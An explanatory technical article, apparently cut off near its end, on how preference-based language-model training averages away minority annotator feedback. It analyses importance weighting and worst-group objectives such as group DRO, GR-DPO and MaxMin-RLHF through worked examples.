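# Upweighting minority feedback: group-weighted and worst-group training objectives

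## Why does ordinary training on human feedback outvote a small group?

Ordinary training on human feedback gives every label the same weight regardless of group, so a small group that disagrees with the rest is usually outvoted. Upweighting minority feedback means training an AI system so that a small group's judgments have more influence than their share of the data would give them. The methods range from multiplying one group's examples by a fixed factor to training for whichever group the system currently serves worst. Most recent interest concerns language models, because developers use judgments from paid annotators to shape these models' behavior, and annotators often disagree. An annotator group is a set of people whose feedback the training procedure treats as one unit. A recorded attribute such as age or country can define the group, or a clustering algorithm can find it in the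 labels.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, after which it can produce many kinds of answers, including bad ones. Developers then use human judgments to steer it, and the dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. Annotators compare or rank outputs. If several people judged the same output, the developer aggregates their judgments. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives any output a score, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

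The training data is usually a set of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating such labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset, because people give them under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may differ.

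To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

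If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by minimising the mean of a logarithmic loss over all $N$ pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Ordinary training on human feedback is average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization. It selects the available model with the lowest mean loss over all examples. Each of the $N$ labels has weight $1/N$ in that mean, whoever gave it.

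The reinforcement learning step then trains the policy, meaning the language model regarded as a distribution over responses, to earn high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run this formula backwards. Any policy $\pi$ implies a reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The extra term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. So direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on the pairs directly, with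 no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right)$$

DPO is simpler to run, but it still fits a Bradley-Terry model to pooled labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that DPO therefore inherits the aggregation problem, because an implicit reward, like an explicit one, does not specify whose preferences count.

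### What the average loss does with two groups

Suppose the annotators fall into groups. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the labels and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at a rate $p_u$. The model is group-blind: it does not know which group a label came from, so it has to give one probability $p$ for everybody. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out what it will learn. The rate at which $y_1$ wins in the pooled data is the share-weighted average of the group rates,

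$$p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u,$$

and the expected loss on this pair is the cross-entropy $-p^*\log p - (1-p^*)\log(1-p)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $p = p^*$. A model with enough freedom to fit the data will therefore reproduce the average of the groups' rates, and in general no group's own rate. Nothing in the argument requires groups of any size. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the same quantity over single annotators and calls it the pooled win probability.

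A second way of writing the loss, also in the MaxMin-RLHF derivation, makes the position of a small group easier to see. Up to a constant, the loss equals

$$\sum_u \eta(u)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how badly the model's probability $p$ fits the rate of group $u$. Each group's misfit enters in proportion to its share. If the groups' rates differ, no single $p$ can bring the sum to zero, and what remains at the best $p$ is a measure of how much the groups disagree. More data will not shrink it.

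Suppose 90% of the labels come from people who prefer a long, detailed answer to a short one 80% of the time, and 10% come from people who prefer it only 10% of the time. The pooled rate is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. The large group's rate is 0.07 away from that and the small group's is 0.63 away, nine times as far. This matches the 9-to-1 ratio of their shares because, with two groups, each group's distance from the average equals the gap between their rates (here 0.7) times the other group's share.

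Lemma 1 of the MaxMin-RLHF paper carries the same idea over to the parameters of the reward model. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters that fit the whole pool and $\phi_u^*$ those that would fit group $u$ alone. Then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

$D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features the model uses to compute rewards. $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is, meaning how much further its preferences lie from those of some reference group than any other group's do. So the guaranteed mismatch grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share shrinks.

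The lemma is narrower than the paper implies by calling it an impossibility result. It assumes unlimited data and a reward that is linear in its features, and it applies only where $\epsilon$ is positive. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is positive whenever they differ. With many groups, it may be positive only for one outlier, and the bound gives no guarantee for a small group with middling views. The proof identifies "the minority" by its distance from the other groups, and size enters only through the factor $1-\eta(u)$. The paper acknowledges that an earlier version of the proof had a bug. For two groups, the averaging argument already establishes nearly everything that matters, with fewer assumptions.

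The dissent is still visible in the reward model after averaging. In the example, the small group lowers the learned probability from 0.80 to 0.73. The dissent almost disappears when the policy is trained to maximise the reward. A probability of 0.73 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.99. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equal odds, the trained policy favours the long answer by about 21,000 to 1. Without the small group, the odds would be about a million to 1, and no user could tell the two models apart. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that strong optimisation magnifies small errors of aggregation, since a slight gap in reward can move a lot of probability. To change which answer the policy gives, the dissenters in the example would have to supply about 43% of the labels.

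Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this with GPT-4 playing two groups of users with different preferences. They trained one reward model on the mixture. With equal numbers, the model predicted the two groups' choices with accuracies of 0.668 and 0.704. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 0.488, worse than a coin toss, and at ten to one it was 0.42. Most of the drop had happened by two to one. This is expected because once the pooled preference rate for a pair of responses crosses one half, a larger majority cannot change which response scores higher. The annotators were scripted and had tidy preferences, so the exact figures are not very informative, but the overall pattern is probably right.

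Outvoting is harder to see in real data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors did the labelling and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, most comparisons were labelled only once, so members of two groups rarely judged the same pair and the data rarely showed a split vote. A dissenter's label on one prompt still competes with other people's labels on similar prompts, because the network fits them all with shared parameters.

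### Votes before training

When several people do label the same item, dissent can disappear before the loss is computed if the developer takes a majority vote and trains only on the winner, called a hard label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this on purpose and treat the minority labels as noise. In the running example, single labels favor the long answer 73% of the time. A majority vote among three annotators drawn at random from the pool picks it 82% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the usual alternative, a soft label, which keeps the proportions of the vote, so that two votes to one becomes 0.67 and 0.33. Training on every individual label is equivalent to training on soft labels if each item has the same number of labels.

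Voting is reasonable when annotators stand in for the researchers. Coyne calls this the extension model of annotation and accepts that a yes-or-no aggregate often suits it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But when annotators are meant to show what a community thinks, the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion, which voting discards. The paper's figures aren't evidence for voting in that case, because they measure agreement with the researchers' own opinion.

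The outvoted annotators may also know the most about the question. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) gives the example of hate speech, where the group a statement targets may disagree with most annotators about whether it is harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the rules that different demographic groups seemed to follow in judging safety with the rules behind the majority vote. The groups closest to the majority vote, including women and white annotators, were also the largest in their demographic categories.

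*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) is the most direct test of what the vote does to a trained model. It uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 contested test posts, all three saw something wrong and disagreed only on whether the post was hateful or offensive. Carelessness does not seem to explain this. The annotators also marked the words behind their decisions, and in 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, the marked words overlapped by half or more.

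They then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged the predictions from these outputs.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
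| Accuracy, posts with agreement | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Muhumuza and colleagues draw, which is that no repair during training works and the remedy has to come earlier, in how people annotate. Accuracy requires one correct answer per post, presumably the majority label when the post is contested, so a model that had learned the minority's view would be scored as wrong. (The paper also says that roughly 70% of predictions on contested posts match the majority, which seems inconsistent with an accuracy of 0.579 on the same posts.) The last row is more informative, because it shows that the models that kept the dissent in training were less confident on disputed posts, so the information did get through.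 It was lost when each model had to name a single category or, with the separate outputs, when the researchers averaged them, a weakness they acknowledge. The 0.73 above was lost in the same way. The study covers one dataset and no reward models, and HateXplain has no information about who the annotators were, so "minority" here means the one annotator in three who disagreed, not a social group.

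There is a contrary result for language models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and found some disagreement on 85.3% of items. They fine-tuned models with DPO on the same ratings, aggregated in several ways. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. The choice of aggregation therefore has real effects, though perhaps not only because it preserves minority views. With about three raters per item, keeping every rating also means more training data, and the study measured toxicity, not whether dissenting raters liked the result better.

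A figure from *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) needs more caution. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, and a single-winner rule would keep only one. But participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two with majority support. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two cannot record, but it does not show that the discarded answers represented distinct points of view.

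Averaging happens inside the training objective, so a different objective can undo it if the dataset records who gave each label. If a vote has already merged the annotators' labels, there may be no minority labels left to reweight. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a public feedback dataset, contains only aggregated scores with no annotator identities, and that preference datasets with individual labels are scarce.

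The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), suggests a remedy in which developers might give more weight to the labels of a minority group's members when a text disproportionately affects that group. Whether this would amount to listening to them depends on the difference between counting and uptake. In counting, feedback affects the result only through the number of labels on each side and their weights. For example, a developer might triple the weight of the annotators who preferred the short answer without knowing why they preferred it. Uptake means considering the reasons for a dissent, then revising a view or standard or explaining why not. The developer might learn that those annotators use screen readers and find long answers tiring to hear, and rewrite the labelling guidelines accordingly.

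## What do importance weighting and worst-group objectives compute?

Importance weighting and worst-group objectives replace the group shares in the average loss with other weights. If $L_u(\theta)$ is the mean loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the labels of group $u$, all of these methods train the model on a sum of the form

$$\sum_u q_u L_u(\theta), \qquad q_u \ge 0, \quad \sum_u q_u = 1.$$

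In average-loss training, $q_u$ is the share $\eta(u)$. In importance weighting, the developer chooses the $q_u$ before training starts. In a worst-group objective, the weights depend on the losses and change as the model changes.

Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B. The majority supplies 90% of the labels and prefers A at a rate of 0.9. The minority supplies 10% and prefers A at a rate of only 0.2. A group-blind model has to output one probability $p$ that an annotator prefers A, and the two groups' losses are

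$$L_{\text{maj}}(p) = -0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p), \qquad L_{\text{min}}(p) = -0.2\log p - 0.8\log(1-p).$$

Average-loss training returns the pooled rate, $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$. The majority's loss is then 0.345 and the minority's is 1.455. Neither group is unanimous, so neither loss can reach zero. The minimum is 0.325 for the majority (at $p = 0.9$) and 0.500 for the minority (at $p = 0.2$). So average-loss training leaves the majority about 0.02 above its minimum and the minority about 0.95 above.

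### Fixed weights

Importance weighting began as a way to estimate an average in one population from a sample of another. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive it in one line. If the training examples $z$ come from one distribution and the developer cares about another, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(z)}{p_{\text{train}}(z)}\,\ell(z)\right].$$

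Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight: how common the example is in the target population, divided by how common it is in the training data. When the target population and the training data differ only in their mix of groups, this weight depends only on the example's group $u$ and equals $w_u = q_u/\eta(u)$.

The usual choice is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, which gives every group the same total weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used this as a baseline, implemented by drawing training examples from each group with equal probability, which has the same effect on average. In the example, each minority label then counts nine times as much as a majority label, and the model outputs $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, which still slightly favors A.

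A developer can also choose something in between. Kimura and Hino describe a variant that raises the ratio $p_{\text{target}}/p_{\text{train}}$ to a power between 0 and 1, which makes training more stable at the cost of some bias. With a power of one half, a minority label counts three times and the model outputs 0.725. In general, if a minority label counts $k$ times as much as a majority label,

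$$p = \frac{0.81 + 0.02k}{0.9 + 0.1k}.$$

At $k = 12$, $p$ is exactly 0.5, and at larger $k$ the model prefers B. At $k = 100$, $p$ is about 0.26. No weighting can push $p$ below the minority's rate of 0.2 or above the majority's 0.9.

The standard justification for importance weights assumes that the distribution of inputs changes while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. If the input is just the prompt and the two responses, that assumption is false here, because changing the mix of groups changes the chance that an annotator prefers A from 0.83 to 0.55. It holds if the input also includes group membership, since each group's own rate stays fixed. The weights can then correctly adjust the data to a target population with known group shares. For example, if half of the users but only a tenth of the annotators belong to the minority, weighting the groups equally corrects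 the mismatch. But if the minority is also a tenth of the users, 0.83 is already the correct estimate of how often users prefer A. Giving the minority more weight is then a decision about how much influence it ought to have, which sampling theory cannot determine.

### The worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does not need a target population. It minimises the worst-group loss, the highest of the groups' mean losses:

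$$\min_\theta \max_u L_u(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive this from what looks like a much more demanding goal. Suppose the developer does not know in what proportions the groups will use the model, and wants the loss to be as low as possible under the least favorable proportions. The objective is then

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_u q_u L_u(\theta),$$

where $q$ ranges over all possible mixtures of the groups. There are infinitely many mixtures, but the maximum over all of them equals the maximum over single groups. To see why, hold the model fixed. The group losses are then fixed numbers, and a weighted average of numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. It reaches the largest when all the weight is on that group. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, put the same point in the language of linear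 programming: a linear function on the set of possible weights attains its maximum at a corner. For the model that outputs 0.83, a population with a minority share of $s$ has a loss of $0.345 + 1.110s$, which is highest when everyone belongs to the minority.

A model with a low worst-group loss also has a low loss on every mixture of the same groups. This guarantee does not cover groups missing from the data or groups whose preferences change.

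The corner argument applies to a fixed model. When the model is trained as the weights change, the final weights usually fall between the corners. Lowering $p$ from 0.83 reduces the minority's loss and raises the majority's, and the larger of the two losses falls until they are equal. Setting $L_{\text{maj}}(p) = L_{\text{min}}(p)$ gives $0.7\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0$, so $p = 0.5$, and both losses equal $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. For $p = 0.5$ to minimize a weighted loss, the weights must satisfy $0.9\,q_{\text{maj}} + 0.2\,q_{\text{min}} = 0.5$. This gives 3/7 (about 0.43) for the majority and 4/7 (about 0.57) for the minority.

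| Objective | Total weight, majority / minority | One minority label counts as | $p$ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.90 / 0.10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.345 | 1.455 | 0.456 |
| Equal group weights | 0.50 / 0.50 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.758 | 0.632 |
| Group DRO | 0.43 / 0.57 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Minority labels only | 0 / 1 | – | 0.20 | 1.471 | 0.500 | 1.374 |

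Group DRO more than halves the minority's loss and doubles the majority's. Because the majority is nine times as large, the loss over the whole population rises from 0.456 to 0.693, the same as for a model that assigns probability 0.5 to each response in every comparison.

Published examples of worst-group training can hide a drop in overall accuracy. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) show a simple classifier that is right for 97% of a majority and 58% of a minority under average-loss training, and for 83% and 82% under worst-group training. They report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population, accuracy over everyone falls.

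### Why the answer is one half

The 0.5 in the example does not come from the particular numbers. Whenever two groups lie on opposite sides of one half, group DRO with the log loss returns 0.5. The proof takes a few lines. Write the loss of a group with preference rate $p_u$ as

$$L_u(p) = -\log(1-p) - p_u \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ the second term vanishes, and every group has a loss of $\log 2$ whatever its rate. Now suppose $p > 1/2$. The log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ are positive, so a group with $p_u < 1/2$ has a loss of

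$$L_u(p) > -\log(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(p(1-p)\big) > \log 2.$$

The last step holds because $p(1-p) < 1/4$ unless $p = 1/2$. If $p < 1/2$, the same reasoning applies to a group with $p_u > 1/2$. Some group's loss therefore exceeds $\log 2$ whenever $p \neq 1/2$, so $p = 1/2$ is the only minimiser.

The proof does not use the groups' shares. The output is 0.5 whether the minority supplies 40% of the labels or 0.1%, and whether it prefers A at a rate of 0.49 or 0.01. The number of groups does not matter either, as long as at least one group's rate lies on each side of 0.5.

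Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, present a much more general theorem and trace its log-loss case back at least to Topsøe in 1979. Given a closed and convex set of probability distributions, the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss is the member of the set with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. In the example, the set contains every mixture of the two groups, so it covers all rates from 0.2 to 0.9, and 0.5 has the highest entropy among them. The theorem also applies to more than two responses. Suppose one group chooses among three responses with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The highest-entropy mixture is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The model gives equal probability to the two responses the groups disagree about, and gives the third the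 same low probability that both groups do.

Worst-group training leaves the model at 0.5, which favors neither A nor B. The minority prefers B four times in five, so a model that adopted its view would output 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and even starting odds, as before, the trained policy favors A by more than seven million to 1 at $p = 0.83$, by about 7 to 1 at 0.55, and not at all at 0.50. But equal rewards leave the starting model's odds unchanged, so if that model already favored A, the policy still favors A after worst-group training.

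When every group's preference rate lies on the same side of one half, group DRO returns the rate closest to one half and puts all the weight on the group that holds it. If the majority prefers A at a rate of 0.9 and the minority at 0.6, the output is 0.6, the minority's rate. If the majority prefers A at 0.6 and the minority at 0.9, the output is also 0.6, and the minority's labels have no influence. Average-loss training would give 0.63 in the second case. Group DRO therefore favors groups with high loss, whatever their size. Under the log loss, a divided group has a higher minimum loss than a nearly unanimous one, a problem that becomes acute when a group labels at random.

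The final weights follow the same logic. When two groups lie on opposite sides, the weights balance like a lever:

$$q_1\,\big|p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| = q_2\,\big|p_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|.$$

In the example, the minority gets the larger weight because its rate is closer to one half than the majority's: 0.3 away, compared with 0.4. A stronger minority preference against A would therefore reduce the minority's weight. If the minority preferred A at a rate of only 0.05, its weight would drop to about 0.47, less than equal weighting would give it.

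The analysis so far covers a single preference rate, but a real dataset has thousands of prompts. Group DRO uses one weight per group and compares the groups' losses averaged over all prompts. Suppose half the prompts are like the example, and on the other half the majority prefers A at 0.6 and the minority at 0.1. Group DRO then puts a weight of about 0.55 on the majority, and a model that can fit each kind of prompt separately ends up at about 0.59 on the first kind and 0.38 on the second. Each output leans towards the group with the stronger preference on that kind of prompt, which seems a more sensible compromise than indifference everywhere. On prompts where the groups agree, the model learns their shared rate whatever the weights.

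### Changing what counts as worst

The indifference result also depends on comparing raw losses. Słowik and Bottou recommend subtracting a constant $r_u$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_u \big(L_u(\theta) - r_u\big).$$

One natural constant is the lowest loss the model could reach if it trained on that group alone. Subtracting it gives the group's excess loss, or regret, and the objective then protects the group whose loss is furthest above its own minimum. In the example, this moves the output from 0.50 to about 0.56, where both groups are about 0.276 above their minimum. The majority gets slightly more than half of the weight because it is closer to unanimous and so has a lower minimum loss. Słowik and Bottou regard the constants as a statement of which gaps between groups are acceptable, and say that mathematics cannot settle this. Plain group DRO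 sets every constant to zero, which is also a choice, though a developer who uses it may not notice having made it.

A single outlying group can also dominate the maximum, so that the objective neglects all the others. For this reason, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, minimise the average of the $k$ highest group losses. This is group DRO when $k = 1$ and equal group weighting when $k$ is the number of groups, so the developer can use $k$ to move between the 0.50 and the 0.55 of the example.

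### How training finds the weights

Computing every group's exact loss at each step would be far too slow for a large network. Sagawa and colleagues introduced an online algorithm that keeps a running weight for each group and adjusts it after each example or small batch. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted it to preference pairs. Applied to the DPO loss, their method is group robust direct preference optimization (GR-DPO). Their model is group-conditioned, since the prompt includes the group, but the steps would be the same for a group-blind model. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $N_u$ the number from group $u$, and $a$ and $b$ two step sizes. Starting from some set of group weights (Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use equal ones), the algorithm repeats these steps:

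1. Draw a group $u$ with probability $N_u/N$, then draw one preference pair from it and compute the loss $\ell$ on that pair.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the scaled loss: $q_u \leftarrow q_u \exp\big(a\,\tfrac{N}{N_u}\,\ell\big)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair, scaled by the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - b\,q_u\,\tfrac{N}{N_u}\nabla_\theta \ell$.

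(Ramesh and colleagues' description of the algorithm drops the minus sign from the DPO loss. Taken literally, it would shrink the weights of the groups with the highest losses.)

The factor $N/N_u$ compensates for how rarely a small group is drawn. Before the weights are rescaled, the logarithm of each group's weight grows by $a L_u$ per step on average, whatever the group's size. The weights therefore reflect the losses each group has accumulated since training began.

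In the example with $p = 0.83$, let the starting weights be equal, both step sizes be 0.01, and the log-odds of $p$ be the model's only parameter. One draw in ten comes from the minority. If that draw is a label for B, the loss is $-\log 0.17 \approx 1.77$, the scaled loss is 17.7, and the minority's weight rises from 0.500 to 0.544. The gradient step then lowers $p$ from 0.830 to about 0.824. A majority label for A has a loss of 0.19, which moves the majority's weight from 0.5000 to 0.5005 and barely changes $p$. As long as the minority's loss is higher, its weight tends to grow and lower $p$. If $p$ falls below one half, the majority has the higher loss and the effect reverses. The two effects balance only at $p = 0.5$, with weights of 3/7 and 4/7.

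An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues trained at each step on whichever group currently had the highest loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. In the example, such a rule would pull the model towards 0.2 whenever $p$ was above one half and towards 0.9 whenever it was below. Changing the group weights gradually avoids these jumps and makes a convergence proof possible. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the worst-group loss comes within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best achievable value after $T$ steps, so four times as many steps halve the bound on the gap. Ramesh and colleagues prove a similar rate for their version and point out that the conditions hold when a developer fine-tunes only the last layer of a language model. Neither proof covers training a whole network. Both proofs also apply to the average of the parameters over all the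 steps, whereas the algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues outputs the final parameters.

When there are many groups, the way an algorithm draws examples affects how many it needs. The theoretical version in Sagawa and colleagues draws from every group equally often. According to Zhang and colleagues, the number of examples it needs for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Their own methods need a number that grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, which is close to the best any algorithm can do. For a dataset with fifty countries, the two bounds differ by a factor of about fifty. One of their methods treats training as a game between a player who chooses the model and an opponent who chooses the group weights to make the loss as high as possible. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) uses the same framing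 and points out that the player choosing the model needs only one example per round, drawn from a group with probability equal to its current weight.

### Could fixed weights do the same?

In the example, fixed weights could match group DRO, since a factor of 12 on each minority label gives the same 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, any group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. These weights are hard to know in advance because they depend on the groups' preference rates, which are 0.9 and 0.2 in the example. If the minority's rate were 0.4, reaching 0.5 would take a factor of 36, while the inverse-frequency rule would give 9 in both cases. This is one reason why inverse-frequency weights can perform worse than group DRO, as they did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on images and language.

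Sagawa and colleagues use an example with two data points to show that fixed weights can fail to match group DRO when losses are not convex, as in neural networks. Group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. This happens because minimising a weighted sum selects a model that does well on one point and badly on the other, rather than the compromise that group DRO finds.

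Słowik and Bottou think the gap matters little in practice. They prove that even without convexity, a group DRO solution is a stationary point of some fixed weighted loss, meaning the slope there is zero, though the point might be a maximum instead of a minimum. Algorithms that adjust the weights gradually cannot settle at a maximum either, so they also miss the solutions that fixed weights miss. They conclude that running such an algorithm is not substantially different from minimising a well-chosen weighted loss. That seems right about which models training can reach, but it does not help a developer who must choose the weights before seeing any results.

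For a developer who wants to give a minority more influence, the main practical difference between the two methods is how the minority's weight is set. With importance weighting, someone has to decide that a minority label counts nine times, and can be asked to defend that figure. With group DRO, the developer chooses the groups and the loss, and the weight then depends on how far each group's preferences are from an even split, which is a strange basis for deciding how much influence a group should have.

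## How are these objectives applied to preference data, and what have they achieved?

With preference data, developers can apply a worst-group objective either to the loss on each group's labels or to the reward that each group's own reward model gives the trained policy. In the main published tests, the worst-off group usually does better than under ordinary training, often by a modest amount. All of these tests use simulated preferences or survey answers rather than labels from people who compared an AI system's responses and disagreed.

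### The worst group's loss

GR-DPO, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, adds a description of the group to the prompt. In their test with survey data, each prompt begins "Opinion of people in", followed by a country's name, the question and the answer options. This conditions the model on the group, so it can give one answer for Egypt and another for Japan, and the same question can appear several times in the data with different preferred answers. Training minimises the highest of the groups' mean DPO losses. As in ordinary DPO, each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

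A group-conditioned model can predict a different probability for each group. With enough capacity and data, it could fit each group separately regardless of how the groups are weighted. The weights matter because the groups share parameters, so an update that improves the answers for Japan also changes the answers for Egypt.

Ramesh and colleagues also offer a version with a squared loss, because the DPO loss behaves badly when each pair has a single label. The observed preference rate for such a pair is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so the penalty on drifting from the starting model loses its force. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method, avoids this by giving the gap a finite target. Let $h$ be the log-probability ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is then

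$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

and the group-robust version, GR-IPO, minimises the highest group mean of this loss. The target can still be extreme. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value in the survey test, it is 50, which would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

Squaring the loss does not remove the indifference that group DRO produces in a group-blind model. Let $h$ now measure the preference for A over B. A group that prefers A at a rate of $p_u$ has a mean loss of

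$$h^2 - \frac{h\,(2p_u - 1)}{\beta} + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

Every group has the same loss at $h = 0$. Moving $h$ away from zero favors one response and raises the loss of any group that mostly prefers the other. If the groups disagree about which response is better, the model therefore stays at $h = 0$, where it started.

In the convergence guarantee for GR-DPO, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N/N_{\min}$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of its smallest group. If the algorithm instead draws from every group equally often, the number of groups replaces this ratio in the bound. For two groups, one with 10% of the labels, the factor falls from 10 to 2. Ramesh and colleagues still draw in proportion to group size because they found this numerically more stable.

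### The worst group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF, introduced by Chakraborty and colleagues, keeps the separate reward model that DPO removes, and trains one for each group. It does not need to know the groups in advance. It finds them by expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting a model when some variable, here group membership, is missing from the data:

1. Start with one reward model for each group that the developer expects.
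2. Assign each annotator to the reward model under which that annotator's labels are most probable.
3. Refit each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The procedure requires a record of which labels came from the same person, but not of age or country, and someone has to choose the number of groups.

The second stage trains a single policy for everyone:

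$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In each round, the algorithm scores the policy's responses with every reward model, finds the group with the lowest average reward, and takes a reinforcement learning step using only that group's reward.

Rewards are harder to compare across groups than losses, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two rewards. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards does not affect how well its model fits the labels, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. In the earlier example, the majority prefers A at a rate of 0.9 and the minority at 0.2, so the fitted reward gaps between A and B are 2.20 for the majority and −1.39 for the minority. The table shows the policy that maximises the lowest group reward under three choices of constants, ignoring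 the penalty on drift.

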